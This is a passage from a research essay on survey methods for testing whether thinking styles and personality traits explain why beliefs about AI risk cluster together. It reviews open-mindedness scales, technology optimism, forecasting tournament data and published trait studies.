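The 4-Component Thinking Styles Questionnaire provides good evidence that thinking-style measures capture several traits rather than a single one called reflectiveness, so one questionnaire may not be enough. Its developers collected 265 items from 15 published scales and gave each of 774 people a random selection, along with the Cognitive Reflection Test. They kept the 50 items that correlated at least .21 with scores on the test, then cut these to 24 through further studies, in four groups of six. The groups measure actively open-minded thinking, closed-minded thinking (seeing truth in black and white), preference for intuition and preference for effortful thinking. All the items in the last group come from the need for cognition scale.

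In a sample of about 400 Americans, open-minded thinking correlated .33 with effortful thinking, −.46 with intuition and −.19 with closed-mindedness. A correlation of .33 means that open-minded and effortful thinking share only about 11% of their variance, so many people enjoy thinking hard without being especially willing to change their minds. A statistical model with four correlated traits fitted the answers well, whereas a model with a single underlying trait fitted them very badly.

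The four styles also predict different things. Open-minded thinking correlated −.49 with religious belief, whereas effortful thinking correlated only −.15. People who preferred effortful thinking described themselves as happier than average (r = .27), and open-minded people described themselves as slightly less happy (r = −.13). In a later American survey, belief in false claims about COVID-19 correlated −.58 with open-minded thinking, −.41 with effortful thinking and −.30 with the Cognitive Reflection Test. If AI cruxes follow a similar pattern, a researcher who measured only need for cognition could conclude that thinking style explains nothing when a different style explains a good deal.

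Even the modest overlap between the scales may be partly an artefact. The developers worded every item on the open-minded and effortful thinking scales negatively, so people who tend to agree with any statement score low on both, which alone would make the scales correlate. The developers also chose items for their correlation with the Cognitive Reflection Test, so aspects of thinking style unrelated to that test had little chance of being included.

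### Content overlap

*Content overlap* is a fault in which a trait measure's items partly ask about the beliefs the researcher wants to explain. Stanovich and Toplak found an example in their own work. In 1999, Stanovich's group added nine items about revising beliefs to its open-mindedness scale. One item in this style is "Beliefs should always be revised in response to new information or evidence". The item doesn't mention any particular belief, and the group, whose members were all secular, saw no problem.

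Stanovich and Toplak had consistently found correlations of −.25 to −.40 between open-mindedness and religiosity. Years later, other researchers began to report much stronger correlations, from −.58 to −.70. These researchers used short scales of seven or eight items, and 50% to 71% of the items were about revising beliefs, compared with 24% to 30% in the longer scales from Stanovich and Toplak's group.

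Stanovich and Toplak suspected that religious and secular respondents interpret the word "belief" differently. A religious respondent may take it to mean religious faith, which few people would give up because of one piece of evidence. A secular respondent may think of something trivial, such as which shop has the better deli counter. Both answer honestly, but the religious respondent is considering a belief that is harder to give up. In an experiment published in 2019, they confirmed that the word affects religious people's answers more and inflates the correlation.

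Pennycook and colleagues randomly gave each respondent one of two versions of the eight-item scale, one about changing "beliefs" and the other about changing "opinions".

| Correlation of open-mindedness with | "Beliefs" version | "Opinions" version |
|---|---|---|
| Religious belief | −.42 | −.20 |
| Traditional moral values | −.37 | −.17 |
| Conservative opinions | −.55 | −.36 |

Both versions had almost the same alpha (.72 and .74), so extra random error can't account for the lower correlations. The comparison is imperfect because Pennycook and colleagues also reworded one item to balance positive and negative statements. They also note that people may be more willing to change opinions, which can be matters of taste, than beliefs about facts. Even so, much of the original correlation seems to have come from one word. Stanovich and Toplak put the real correlation with religiosity between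 −.20 and −.30. They also found that the other items in their scale predicted superstition and conspiracy beliefs just as well as the belief-revision items did, so removing the faulty wording need not make the scale much less predictive.

Content overlap matters more in the test of a shared disposition than in an ordinary study, because the share of the link that a trait explains depends on the product of its correlations with the two cruxes. Suppose two cruxes correlate at .40 and the trait's true correlation with each is .20. The trait then accounts for .04, or 10% of the link. If overlapping wording raises both of the trait's correlations to .42, its apparent contribution becomes .18, or 44% of the link, more than four times the true share.

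Openness questionnaires can have the same fault. One inventory that Stanovich and Toplak once borrowed from scores people as less open if they think society should look to religious authorities on moral questions. It has no matching item about deference to secular authorities, so religious people are bound to score lower. Stanovich and Toplak dropped these items. They also dropped the inventory's items on interest in ideas, such as one about enjoying mind-twisting puzzles, which they considered closer to need for cognition.

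A well-worded scale can still correlate with politics, so a researcher needs to check whether it measures anything more. In Stanovich and Toplak's *Trust and Contested Beliefs*, open-mindedness correlated .36 with liberalism even on a scale that avoided the word "belief". To test whether the scale only measured liberalism, they chose nine disputed claims that liberals were more likely to accept. They left out claims that appeal to conservatives because an open-minded person might reject a dubious one either for lack of evidence or out of liberal loyalty. Belief that Donald Trump's campaign staged the July 2024 attempt on his life, one of the nine claims, correlated .34 with liberalism but −.15 with open-mindedness. Open-mindedness had no significant positive correlation with belief in any of the nine.

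The same approach would work for AI. People who worry about AI may be more likely than others to believe the false claim that data centres already use most of the world's electricity. If open-mindedness correlates with worry about AI but not with believing that claim, the open-mindedness scale is probably not just measuring which side people are on. The study should also include a false claim that appeals to people who dismiss the risk, in case the open-minded respondents in its sample are on that side instead.

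### Why technology optimism is the hardest trait to separate

*Technology optimism* is the trait most likely to influence AI cruxes and the hardest to measure independently of them. Political open-mindedness and artistic curiosity are about other subjects, but any complete measure of attitudes to technology has to include AI.

The Technology Readiness Index is a 36-statement questionnaire that A. Parasuraman published in 2000 to predict how people take to new products and services. Its ten-item optimism scale has an alpha of about .8. One item, about whether technology gives people more freedom of mobility, has no obvious connection to AI risk. Another, about feeling confident that machines will do what people have instructed them to do, is nearly a question about AI risk itself. Someone who expects AI systems to resist being turned off can hardly agree with it, however much they admire other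 technology. The questionnaire's separate scale for insecurity about technology includes the statement that people need to check automated processes carefully for mistakes. Anyone who works on AI safety would presumably agree, because checking automated systems is their job.

Deleting the items about automation solves only part of the problem. The optimism scale also includes the statement that technology gives people more control over their daily lives. The statement doesn't mention AI, but respondents may interpret "technology" differently, as they did "belief" in the open-mindedness scale. Someone who has spent the week reading about AI agents may think of those, while someone else thinks of washing machines. People with the strongest views about AI are the most likely to think of it.

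The most thorough solution is to name specific technologies. Respondents could say how far they expect benefits to outweigh harms for nuclear power, genetically modified crops, vaccines, high-speed rail and desalination, or whether engineers will solve the problems each has caused. But specific technologies have political associations. Pennycook and colleagues asked a representative American sample about 13 scientific topics. Where liberals and conservatives differed, conservatives usually took the less scientific view, but liberals were more likely to oppose nuclear power. A scale of only nuclear power questions would therefore partly measure politics. Mixing technologies with different political associations reduces this problem.

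Asking about specific technologies also tests whether general technology optimism exists. If people who trust vaccines are no more likely than others to trust nuclear power or genetically modified crops, alpha will be low and there is no general trait to explain beliefs about AI risk. If the answers do correlate, the researcher can average them into a trait score that includes nothing about AI.

She can also measure how much the general wording matters, with the method Pennycook and colleagues used for "beliefs". Half her respondents, chosen at random, would rate statements about "technology", and the other half would rate the same statements about "medical, transport and energy technology". Someone who is optimistic about technology in general should answer both versions in much the same way. So if the first version correlates more strongly with the AI cruxes and both are equally reliable,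 the difference is probably due to content overlap.

The direction of technology optimism's effect is clear for the off switch and the exaggerated warnings, but not for every crux. Optimists may also expect AI to become powerful sooner, which is a reason for concern in most arguments about risk. Optimism would then make the link between some cruxes look weaker than it is, as it would for the link between the forecasts of growth and catastrophe.

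### Keeping AI out of the trait score

Careful wording may not be enough if the survey makes people think about AI. A respondent who has just estimated the probability of human extinction may still be thinking about it when she reaches a question on whether people should revise their opinions. The simplest precaution is to measure traits and cruxes in separate sessions, at least a week or two apart, with the traits first. The first invitation shouldn't mention AI, and an anonymous code can link each person's two sets of answers.

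Research on religion gives some idea of how much question order matters. People who do well on reasoning problems tend to be less religious, but critics suggested that this was an order effect, because studies usually asked about religion after the problems. Four later studies asked about religion in a separate session and still found the correlation. Pennycook and colleagues also found similar results whether people completed the open-mindedness scale at the start or near the end. Order may not matter for AI either, but using two sessions is a simple precaution. The main drawback is that some people won't return for the second, so the researcher should compare their trait scores with those of the people who did.

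Every item should also go through judges before anyone answers it. The judges should come from both sides of the AI debate. Stanovich and Toplak say that greater diversity of views in their own laboratory might have led them to drop the faulty items sooner, and that they would have noticed the problem faster had the correlations pointed the other way. A suitable procedure has four steps:

1. Ask ten or so judges to imagine two people who are alike in everything except their views on AI, and to say whether those two would answer the item differently.
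2. Remove or rewrite any item that two or more judges flag.
3. Have about twenty pilot respondents, including some who work on AI, say aloud what each remaining item brings to mind, and rewrite any item that makes several of them think of AI.
4. Calculate the results with and without the items that received a single flag.

The last step shows how much the result depends on borderline items. If removing two of thirteen items halves the explained share, the trait as a whole does not account for the original share.

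Self-report has another weakness that screening can't remove. Most trait scales and most crux questions ask people to agree or disagree with statements, so some people's habits of choosing extreme options or agreeing with almost everything affect both. Performance tasks such as the bat-and-ball problem avoid this, because a habit of agreeing doesn't help people solve them. They also measure what people do instead of what they approve of.

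The Cognitive Reflection Test is one such task, but it also depends on arithmetic. For open-mindedness, *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration* (Haran, Ritov and Mellers, 2013) offers a better model. Participants estimated uncertain quantities, and in some conditions they could control how much information they collected first. A researcher could ask about river lengths or football results and record how much evidence each person gathers before settling on an answer, and how much of that evidence might contradict their first guess. If the questionnaire and the task both account for the correlation between two cruxes, the way people habitually answer questionnaires is a less likely explanation. If only the questionnaire does, those habits may be the explanation, although a task with few trials may also fail because its scores are unreliable.

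### Trust in long arguments on other subjects

None of the standard traits captures the concerned forecasters' readiness to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. Readers of the project's summary questioned whether that readiness extends beyond AI. Researchers can check this with a tailored measure of how much people trust such arguments on subjects where they haven't taken a side.

Each item would consist of a short theoretical argument and its conclusion. History is a good source of arguments because theory has sometimes been right against common sense and sometimes wrong when it seemed safe. In the early nineteenth century, Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light implied that the shadow of a small disc should have a bright spot at its centre. Siméon Poisson considered this absurd and presented it as an objection, but François Arago did the experiment and saw the spot. In the 1980s,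 doctors knew that patients with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, and that certain drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats. It seemed to follow that the drugs would save lives, but in a large trial, patients who took them died more often than patients who took a placebo.

The researcher would need perhaps a dozen arguments like these, but less famous, from fields such as ecology, economics, medicine and engineering. The theory should turn out right in half of them. Half the conclusions should be alarming and half reassuring, or the measure will partly capture pessimism. She should also avoid subjects often discussed alongside AI risk, such as engineered pandemics, the simulation argument and the value of future generations. People who have read widely about AI risk have often read about them too, and their answers would reflect that reading as well as their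 general trust in theory.

For each item, respondents would first see the conclusion alone and estimate the probability that it is true. They would then read the argument and estimate again. The change in log-odds measures how far the argument moved them. A move from 20% to 50% is a change of about 1.4. Scoring the change instead of the second estimate keeps people from looking trusting just because they already found the conclusion plausible.

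Each respondent would see half the arguments in a two-step version and half in a six-step version, assigned at random. The main score is the average shift for the long versions. The average shift for the short versions serves as a control, because some people move a long way in response to any argument. The trait suggested by the forecasting project is specifically a tolerance for length, so among people who respond similarly to short arguments, those with more of the trait should shift more on long ones. The test should also include a few arguments with an obvious flaw. Anyone who is moved as much by those as by the sound ones is credulous, which is a different explanation for accepting alarming conclusions.

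A follow-up question can show why someone distrusts a long argument. After the second estimate, respondents would rate how likely each step is, assuming the earlier steps are true. Suppose someone gives each of the six steps 90%. The probability that every step holds is 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 53%, and the conclusion should be at least that likely, since it could also be true for other reasons. If the same person gave the conclusion only 10%, no particular step explains the doubt. They distrust the chain as a whole, perhaps because they suspect an error that nobody has spotted. The skeptics described this kind of wariness. Someone who gives the conclusion 10% because they consider two of the steps very unlikely has an ordinary disagreement about facts.

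The score describes a disposition, not how rational someone is, so a wary respondent isn't necessarily making a mistake. A long argument is more likely to fail than any one of its steps, and the heart drugs show how much harm trusting such an argument can do.

Unlike technology optimism, trust in theory clearly predicts how the forecasting project's most puzzling pair of beliefs should correlate. The cases for explosive growth and catastrophe both rest more on theory than on precedent, so trust in theory should raise both forecasts and make them correlate positively. If long arguments about ecology or medicine move people who expect catastrophe no more than they move others, their trust in theory is specific to AI. But the measure is new, so the researcher should pilot it and check that the dozen shifts correlate with one another before drawing that conclusion.

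### Choosing and wording the crux questions

The cruxes need the same scrutiny as the traits, because a correlation created by the wording needs no psychological explanation. A person who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2050 can't consistently give less than 10% by 2100, because the longer period includes the shorter one. The two answers will therefore correlate across people regardless of their dispositions. The same problem arises when researchers ask whether AI will escape human control and whether it will escape control and cause a catastrophe. They can separate the two by changing the second question to how likely a catastrophe is if AI does escape control.

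Overlap is sometimes less obvious, as in Field's statement that AGI is "too far away to worry about", which combines a forecast with an attitude. Someone who expects AGI in 60 years but is already worried has to disagree with it, even though their forecast might suggest agreement. Because of the attitude, the statement should correlate with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, and an anxious temperament might affect both through the word "worry" alone. Asking what year AGI will arrive removes the attitude. It also helps to vary whether agreement is the reassuring answer, because if it is for every crux, a tendency to agree with anything will look like a cluster of beliefs.

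If respondents can answer zero, the researcher has to replace those answers with some small number, because the log-odds of zero are minus infinity. An answer of 0.1% becomes about −6.9 and one in a million becomes about −13.8, twice as far from even odds. A few such answers can dominate a correlation. It is better to ask for odds in the form "1 in ___", which lets people distinguish between very small risks. Any remaining zeros should be set to a value fixed in the plan, such as half the smallest answer the survey accepts. Repeating the analysis with ranks, which depend only on the order of people's answers, shows whether the result depends on that value.

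## How well these traits have predicted views of AI

No published study appears to have measured both traits and several cruxes about AI risk in the same people, which the full test requires. Most published work relates traits to a single score for attitudes to AI. Those results can't show how much of a belief cluster a trait explains, but they do suggest an upper limit, because a trait that barely predicts either of two beliefs can't be the main reason they go together.

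The data for a rough version of the test may already exist. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) describes a survey of 1,850 people that included four need-for-cognition items and five statements about the risks of AI, covering job losses, existential threats, military escalation, loss of control over our lives and the manipulation of voters. Alpha for the five statements is .83, which implies an average correlation of about .49 between pairs of statements (calculated here). Part of that may come from a habit of agreeing, since agreement means worry on all five. But the answers clearly cluster, and anyone with the raw data could check how far the correlations fall when need for cognition is held fixed. Need for cognition would have to correlate about .50 with each statement to account for half of a correlation of .49. None of the traits in the studies below correlates that strongly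 with any view of AI.

Another survey covered more beliefs but compared the answers by politics and gender, which may matter for AI cruxes but aren't thinking styles. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies reasoning and decision-making, asked Americans about 16 separate AI concerns. Respondents were much less worried about the suffering of AIs themselves than about any of the other 15.

### The Big Five and general attitudes to AI

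Three studies relate the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) to how favourably people view AI. *Attitudes towards AI* (Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 298 Americans recruited through an online work platform, using a 12-item scale of thoughts, feelings and intentions about AI in general. *The relationship between medical students' attitudes toward artificial intelligence and their personality* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 253 students at three Chinese universities, using separate scales for positive and negative attitudes. *The mediating role of positive orientation* (Talik, 2026) analysed 922 Polish adults' answers to four questions about whether AI would benefit their lives, their work and humanity.

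In the table, a positive correlation always means that people with more of the trait view AI more favourably.

| Trait | Stein and colleagues, overall attitude | Qi and colleagues, positive scale | Qi and colleagues, negative scale (reversed) | Talik, overall attitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | .14 | .37 | .25 | .06 |
| Conscientiousness | .08 | −.21 | .00 | .00 |
| Extraversion | .04 | −.03 | .01 | .06 |
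| Agreeableness | .22 | .19 | .33 | −.03 |
| Neuroticism | −.07 | −.04 | −.26 | −.11 |

Qi and colleagues found that more open students were more favourable to AI on both the positive and negative scales. Their summary says that openness went with higher scores for negative attitudes, which is easy to misread because the researchers reversed the items on that scale. Strong agreement with a criticism of AI earned 1 point and strong disagreement earned 5, so a high score means tolerance of AI's faults. Researchers in the Serbian study described below used a version of the same questionnaire in which high scores mean more negative attitudes. Pooling the two studies without checking the scoring would combine correlations with opposite meanings.

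Openness correlates positively in every column, but the correlations range from .06 to .37. Some of the difference probably comes from the questionnaires, because Talik measured each trait with only two items and Qi and colleagues used twelve. Poor measurement is unlikely to account for all of it. Medical students at Chinese universities also differ from a broad sample of Polish adults in age, education and what they are likely to use AI for.

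These correlations are weak evidence for or against the conjecture that people concerned about AI catastrophe are higher on openness. Open people like AI slightly more, which seems to count against the conjecture, but a person can find AI fascinating and also fear it because they expect so much from it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, the concerned forecasters expected AI to be far more powerful and economically important than the skeptics did. A question about whether AI is good or bad can't measure these views separately.

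Agreeableness, the tendency to be warm and cooperative, predicted attitudes as well as openness did in two of the studies and had no relationship with them in the third. A representative American survey about "P(doom)" provides some further evidence that agreeableness matters. According to PsyPost's *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, agreeable people in that survey were more positive about AI, while neurotic and lonely people viewed its large-scale impact less favourably. Perhaps agreeable people rate most things more generously, in which case agreeableness would lower stated concern without affecting beliefs about off switches.

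Stein and colleagues also measured *conspiracy mentality*, a general suspicion that important events result from secret activity. People who scored higher on it viewed AI less favourably (r = −.22), a correlation as strong as any the study found for the Big Five. Older people were also slightly less favourable (r = −.12). Together, age, gender, the Big Five, conspiracy mentality and three antisocial traits (manipulativeness, psychopathy and narcissism) explained about 14% of the variance in attitudes (calculated here from the published test statistic). The researchers name agreeableness, younger age and low conspiracy mentality, but not openness, as the predictors of a favourable view.

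Suspicion could plausibly explain why beliefs about AI risk go together, since suspicious people may doubt companies' assurances about both safety and control. But they may also dismiss warnings about AI if they think companies exaggerate the danger to make their products seem powerful. A single score for how favourably people view AI would average these two reactions together.

### A mediation study with one belief about AI

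Talik proposed that *positive orientation* mediates the effect of personality on attitudes to AI. Positive orientation is a general tendency to view oneself and one's life favourably, made up of self-esteem, optimism and life satisfaction. It correlated .15 with favourable attitudes to AI, the strongest correlation for any trait in the study.

The clearest test involved neuroticism. For each extra point on the neuroticism scale, people scored .35 points lower on attitudes to AI, which were measured on a scale from 4 to 40. With positive orientation held fixed, the difference was .17 points, so positive orientation statistically accounted for about half of a weak relationship. Talik describes this as total mediation because the remaining .17 was not significantly different from zero. That claim is too strong, because the margin of error for the remaining effect runs from about −.39 to .05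 (calculated here), so the data are as compatible with a direct effect of .35 points as with no direct effect.

Agreeableness and conscientiousness had little or no overall relationship with attitudes to AI. Conscientiousness had a positive indirect effect through positive orientation, but the rest of its effect was negative and cancelled this out. Conscientious people in this sample therefore did not like AI more, even though the indirect path was significant.

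The design, like the group claim about superforecasters, involves only one belief about AI, so even a perfect result would explain why neurotic people like AI less but not why cruxes go together.

### Traits and the belief that ChatGPT endangers humanity

One study comes closer to measuring a crux. In *Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?*, Jovančević, Cvetković and colleagues (2026) surveyed 472 adults in Serbia, most of them young and 72% women. They wrote a questionnaire about ChatGPT, with one of its four scales measuring whether people regard the chatbot as a danger to humanity.

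The researchers predicted the answers with a path analysis, a set of regressions estimated jointly, which they ran separately for men and women. Each coefficient is the expected change in the outcome, in standard deviations, when one predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay fixed. The product rule requires correlations, so these coefficients can't go straight into it, but their sizes are informative.

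| Predictor of "danger to humanity" | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Negative attitudes to AI in general | .52 | .50 |
| Positive attitudes to AI in general | .03 | .12 |
| Extraversion | .07 | −.17 |
| Right-wing authoritarianism | .09 | .13 |

Women who were more introverted or higher in right-wing authoritarianism (a preference for tradition, order and obedience to authority) were more likely to see a danger. Neither association was significant among men, but the sample contained far fewer men, and the researchers did not test whether the associations differed between the sexes. The final model has no direct path to perceived danger from openness or from *need for closure*, a dislike of ambiguity that is close to the opposite of open-mindedness.

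The missing paths are weak evidence that those traits don't matter. The personality scales had four items each, with alphas between .29 and .59, and the five need-for-closure items had an alpha of .53. Jovančević and colleagues also removed non-significant paths and modified the model after seeing the data, so they call the analysis exploratory. Some of the significant trait effects could be due to chance, because many were tested. In men, for example, conscientiousness predicted perceived danger only in combination with knowledge of AI, which no existing theory of AI risk beliefs predicts.

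The other half of the table is more useful for judging the studies of general attitudes. People who disliked AI in general were much more likely to call ChatGPT a danger. If the underlying correlation is also about .50, general dislike of AI accounts for only a quarter of the variance in perceived danger. Among women, more positive attitudes went with slightly more perceived danger once negative attitudes were held fixed, so enthusiasm and alarm are evidently not just two ends of one scale.

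So general attitudes are a poor proxy for cruxes. Suppose agreeableness correlates .22 with a favourable view of AI, as in the American sample, and a favourable view correlates −.50 with a belief in danger. If agreeableness affects that belief only by making people like AI more, its correlation with the belief will be −.11. The real correlation could be stronger, because a trait can affect a specific belief without changing whether someone likes AI. For example, trust in long arguments might make people expect catastrophe without changing how much they enjoy chatbots. A weak correlation with general attitudes should therefore lower a researcher's expectations for a trait, but it isn't a reason to drop the trait from the study.

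Even the "danger to humanity" option differs greatly from the questions in Field's survey. Someone might choose it because they think ChatGPT spreads false information or makes students lazy, without ever having thought about whether an AI could resist being turned off.

### Null results for reflection and need for cognition

There is even less evidence on thinking styles, and the outcomes studied are less closely related to AI risk. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) gave 238 people fictitious predictions about their future investing behaviour, supposedly from an AI system, astrology or a personality test. Participants rated how believable each prediction was. The researchers expected analytic thinkers to find the AI predictions more credible than the astrological ones. They measured analytic thinking by combining a version of the Cognitive Reflection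 Test with six need-for-cognition items.

The combined score did not clearly predict how people rated the AI predictions. Each one-point rise in the score went with a rise of 0.13 points, on a scale from 1 to 7, in how valid people found the predictions (95% interval −0.01 to 0.26, p = .065). People one standard deviation above the average score rated them about 0.2 points more valid. The estimated effect on how reliable and useful the predictions seemed was close to zero. Paranormal beliefs predicted validity ratings better, with people one standard deviation higher on those beliefs rating the AI predictions about 0.4 points more valid.

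This null result may not apply to AI risk, for two reasons. First, combining the two measures could hide an effect if reflection made people more sceptical and need for cognition made them more receptive. Second, the outcome is trust in an AI's forecast about oneself, which has no obvious connection with beliefs about whether advanced AI could escape control. Someone who thinks the system predicts behaviour very well might conclude that AI is helpful, or that it is frightening.

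*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 2,691 participants in total and also includes need for cognition as a control variable. In the first study, people could use a chatbot for simple tasks such as naming an Olympic medallist. They used it on 47% of tasks, whereas a separate group predicted that they would use it on 33%. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for need for cognition, so differences in the enjoyment of thinking don't explain it, but this doesn't show that the trait has no effect. The researchers report that, in the second study, people less willing to think were more prone to overestimate how much time AI would save them. These outcomes, too, concern how people use AI and what they expect to gain from it, rather than their beliefs about risk.

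Stein and colleagues, Qi and colleagues, and Talik did not measure actively open-minded thinking, although it is arguably the trait most relevant to how people respond to arguments about AI. There is therefore no evidence, not even a null result, on whether that trait predicts views of AI.

### Pessimism about other catastrophes

A general expectation of disaster could also explain why beliefs about AI risk go together. People who think civilisation is fragile may answer questions about AI takeover, failed off switches and exaggerated warnings differently from people who think it is sturdy. If so, the two groups should also differ in their views of nuclear war and pandemics, even when the questions don't mention AI.

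Billet and colleagues (2026), in *End of world beliefs are common*, provide the largest body of evidence on this. They developed a questionnaire in six pilot studies with 2,079 people, then ran a preregistered survey of 1,409 Americans, nearly a third of whom expected the world to end within their lifetime. The questionnaire has five dimensions:

- how close the end is
- whether humans will cause it
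- whether a divine or supernatural force will cause it
- how much influence the respondent has over it
- whether it will ultimately be good or bad

Beliefs about the end of the world predicted how people viewed economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal and technological risks. According to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, people who thought the end was near and that humans were causing it saw greater risk and supported more extreme action to address those risks. People who thought divine forces were in control were less likely to support prevention.

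The same beliefs helped to predict views on five kinds of risk, which is some evidence for a disposition that crosses subjects. But "apocalyptic thinking" can't be a single trait if two of its dimensions push people in opposite directions on prevention. Technological risk is also a wider category than AI. The most serious difficulty is that the questionnaire's content overlaps with views of AI. A person who expects AI to destroy civilisation in twenty years will say that the end is near and that humans will cause it, so her view of AI raises her score on the trait that is supposed to explain it. To use the questionnaire in a test of AI cruxes, a researcher would have to ask people to set AI aside, or drop the two affected dimensions.

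Forecasts of specific disasters avoid most of that problem. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts estimated the chances of various catastrophes. A "catastrophe" meant more than 10% of humanity dying within five years, and "extinction" included the population falling below 5,000. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median estimates for all causes combined, and Hadshar gives those for AI in a summary written with the institute.

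| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

Experts were more pessimistic in every row, as general pessimism would predict. But the totals include AI, so a disagreement about AI alone would also make them differ. Subtracting the AI figure from the total gives a rough estimate of the risk from other causes. For catastrophe, this leaves about 7 percentage points for superforecasters and 8 for experts. For extinction, it leaves about 0.6 and 3, so the experts' figure is still roughly five times as high. Medians can't strictly be subtracted, and the experts in the AI rows are AI specialists, whereas the totals come from experts in several fields. Still, the figures suggest that the groups' disagreement about catastrophe is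 mainly about AI, while their disagreement about extinction extends to other causes. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that specialists were more pessimistic, especially about long-run threats from AI.

Group medians can't settle whether the shared-disposition account is right, because it is about individuals. Two groups could have the same median forecast for nuclear war even if, within each group, the people most worried about nuclear war were also the most worried about AI. A researcher needs the correlations between individuals' forecasts of AI, nuclear and biological risk, preferably calculated on the log-odds scale, both within each group and across the two combined.

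If those correlations are strong, forecasts of other risks would make a good measure of general pessimism. They are specific, they need not mention AI, and forecasters give them in the same form as their AI estimates. A score might average the log-odds someone gives for a nuclear war, a natural pandemic and a volcanic eruption each killing a tenth of humanity by 2100. Engineered pandemics are less suitable, because many people expect AI to help create them. The question about nuclear war should include the assumption that no AI system plays a part. The score should exclude estimates of total risk, because they include risk from AI.

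Such a score would also reflect how willing people are to give very low probabilities. Some people rarely give any event less than 1%, while others will write one in a million. This difference alone would make forecasts of rare events correlate with one another. Adding rare but welcome events, such as a cure for all cancers by 2035, would help separate this habit from pessimism. If people who give high forecasts of volcanic disaster also give high forecasts of the cure, they tend to overstate small probabilities or expect breaks with the past, rather than being pessimists.

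The tournament also gives evidence on whether skill at forecasting explains low estimates of risk. For questions about the distant future, the organisers scored people on how well they predicted the other participants' forecasts. Hadshar reports that, among both superforecasters and experts, those who scored better gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction. In the best-scoring fifth of superforecasters, the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters as a whole. But superforecasters gained their advantage on this score by predicting one another, and they are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* later reported no correlation between beliefs about existential risk and accuracy on questions about the near future whose answers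 are now known. Skill at short-range prediction therefore doesn't seem to explain who is worried.

### How much of a crux correlation these traits could explain

These findings and the product rule give an estimate of the most that traits of this kind are likely to explain. The table compares the product of a trait's correlations with two cruxes to .40, the correlation between the cruxes in the earlier worked example.

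| Trait's correlation with each crux | Contribution | Share of .40 |
|---|---|---|
| .15 | .02 | 6% |
| .20 | .04 | 10% |
| .30 | .09 | 23% |
| .37 | .14 | 34% |

Positive orientation in the Polish sample is in the first row. Agreeableness and conspiracy mentality in the American sample are just above the second. The last row is openness among the Chinese medical students, on the more favourable of their two scales. Multiplying two modest correlations gives a very small number, so a trait can significantly predict several beliefs and still explain hardly any of the correlation between them. The same trait would explain a larger share of a weaker correlation between beliefs. For example, two trait correlations of .30 would account for 36% of a correlation of .25 between cruxes, the minimum in Field's network.

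Several traits together can do better than one. Their combined strength as predictors of a crux is the *multiple correlation*, R, the correlation between people's actual answers and the best prediction that a regression can make from all the traits. Its square is the share of variance that the traits explain. As described earlier, what the traits jointly contribute to the correlation between two cruxes is the average product of each person's two predictions. For standardized cruxes, the predictions have standard deviations of R(A) and R(B), so

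joint contribution = R(A) × R(B) × correlation between the two predictions

The correlation between the two predictions can't exceed 1, so the traits' contribution can't exceed R(A) × R(B). It equals that product only if the traits matter in the same proportions for both cruxes. If openness predicts one belief and agreeableness the other, the two predictions may hardly correlate, in which case the traits will explain very little of the link, however well they predict each belief.

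When the traits predict both cruxes equally well, the ceiling is R squared, the share of variance explained. It can therefore be read directly from published studies, on the generous assumption that traits predict cruxes as well as they predict general attitudes.

| Study | Variance in attitudes explained | Ceiling as a share of .40 |
|---|---|---|
| Talik, neuroticism and positive orientation | 3% | 8% |
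| Stein and colleagues, all traits with age and gender | 14% | 35% |
| Qi and colleagues, three traits with age, gender and year of study | 25% | 62% |

The figure for the medical students is probably too high. Qi and colleagues first picked the traits that correlated with attitudes in their sample, then used a stepwise procedure to choose among them. Selecting traits this way tends to exaggerate how well they predict attitudes. Nobody has repeated the analysis on new students.

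The same study measured two outcomes, so the traits' actual contribution to a correlation can be compared with its ceiling. The ceiling for the correlation between the students' positive attitudes toward AI and their tolerance of its faults is about .25. Together the traits contribute between .17 and .20 (calculated here from the published coefficients, ignoring the demographic variables). Openness and agreeableness predicted higher scores on both scales, but conscientiousness predicted only the first and neuroticism only the second, so those two traits added almost nothing to the correlation. The two scales are also much closer in meaning than most pairs of cruxes. A trait that affects both scales may affect only one of two more distant beliefs, such as those about timelines and off switches.

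Going by the American figures, a full set of personality traits would account for at most about a third of a correlation of .40 between two cruxes, and probably much less. The most predictive single trait in that sample would account for 12%, assuming it correlated .22 with each crux. These estimates use raw questionnaire scores, which contain random error, and they rely on general attitudes toward AI because data on the cruxes were lacking. They also leave out the traits most directly connected to AI risk, technology optimism and trust in long arguments. For either of these to explain half of a correlation of .40, it would have to correlate about .45 with both cruxes, which is about twice the strongest correlation Stein and colleagues found.

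## Measurement error and sample size

The estimates for existing traits are probably too low, because they use raw questionnaire scores. Two people with the same score on a technology-optimism scale seldom have exactly the same level of optimism. One of them may have misread a question or answered it in a bad mood. Actual optimism therefore varies even among people with equal scores, and the more optimistic among them will be more likely to trust the off switch and to think the warnings exaggerated. As a result, the two cruxes will still correlate after a researcher controls for the score, even if optimism fully explains the correlation.

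### What a noisy score leaves behind

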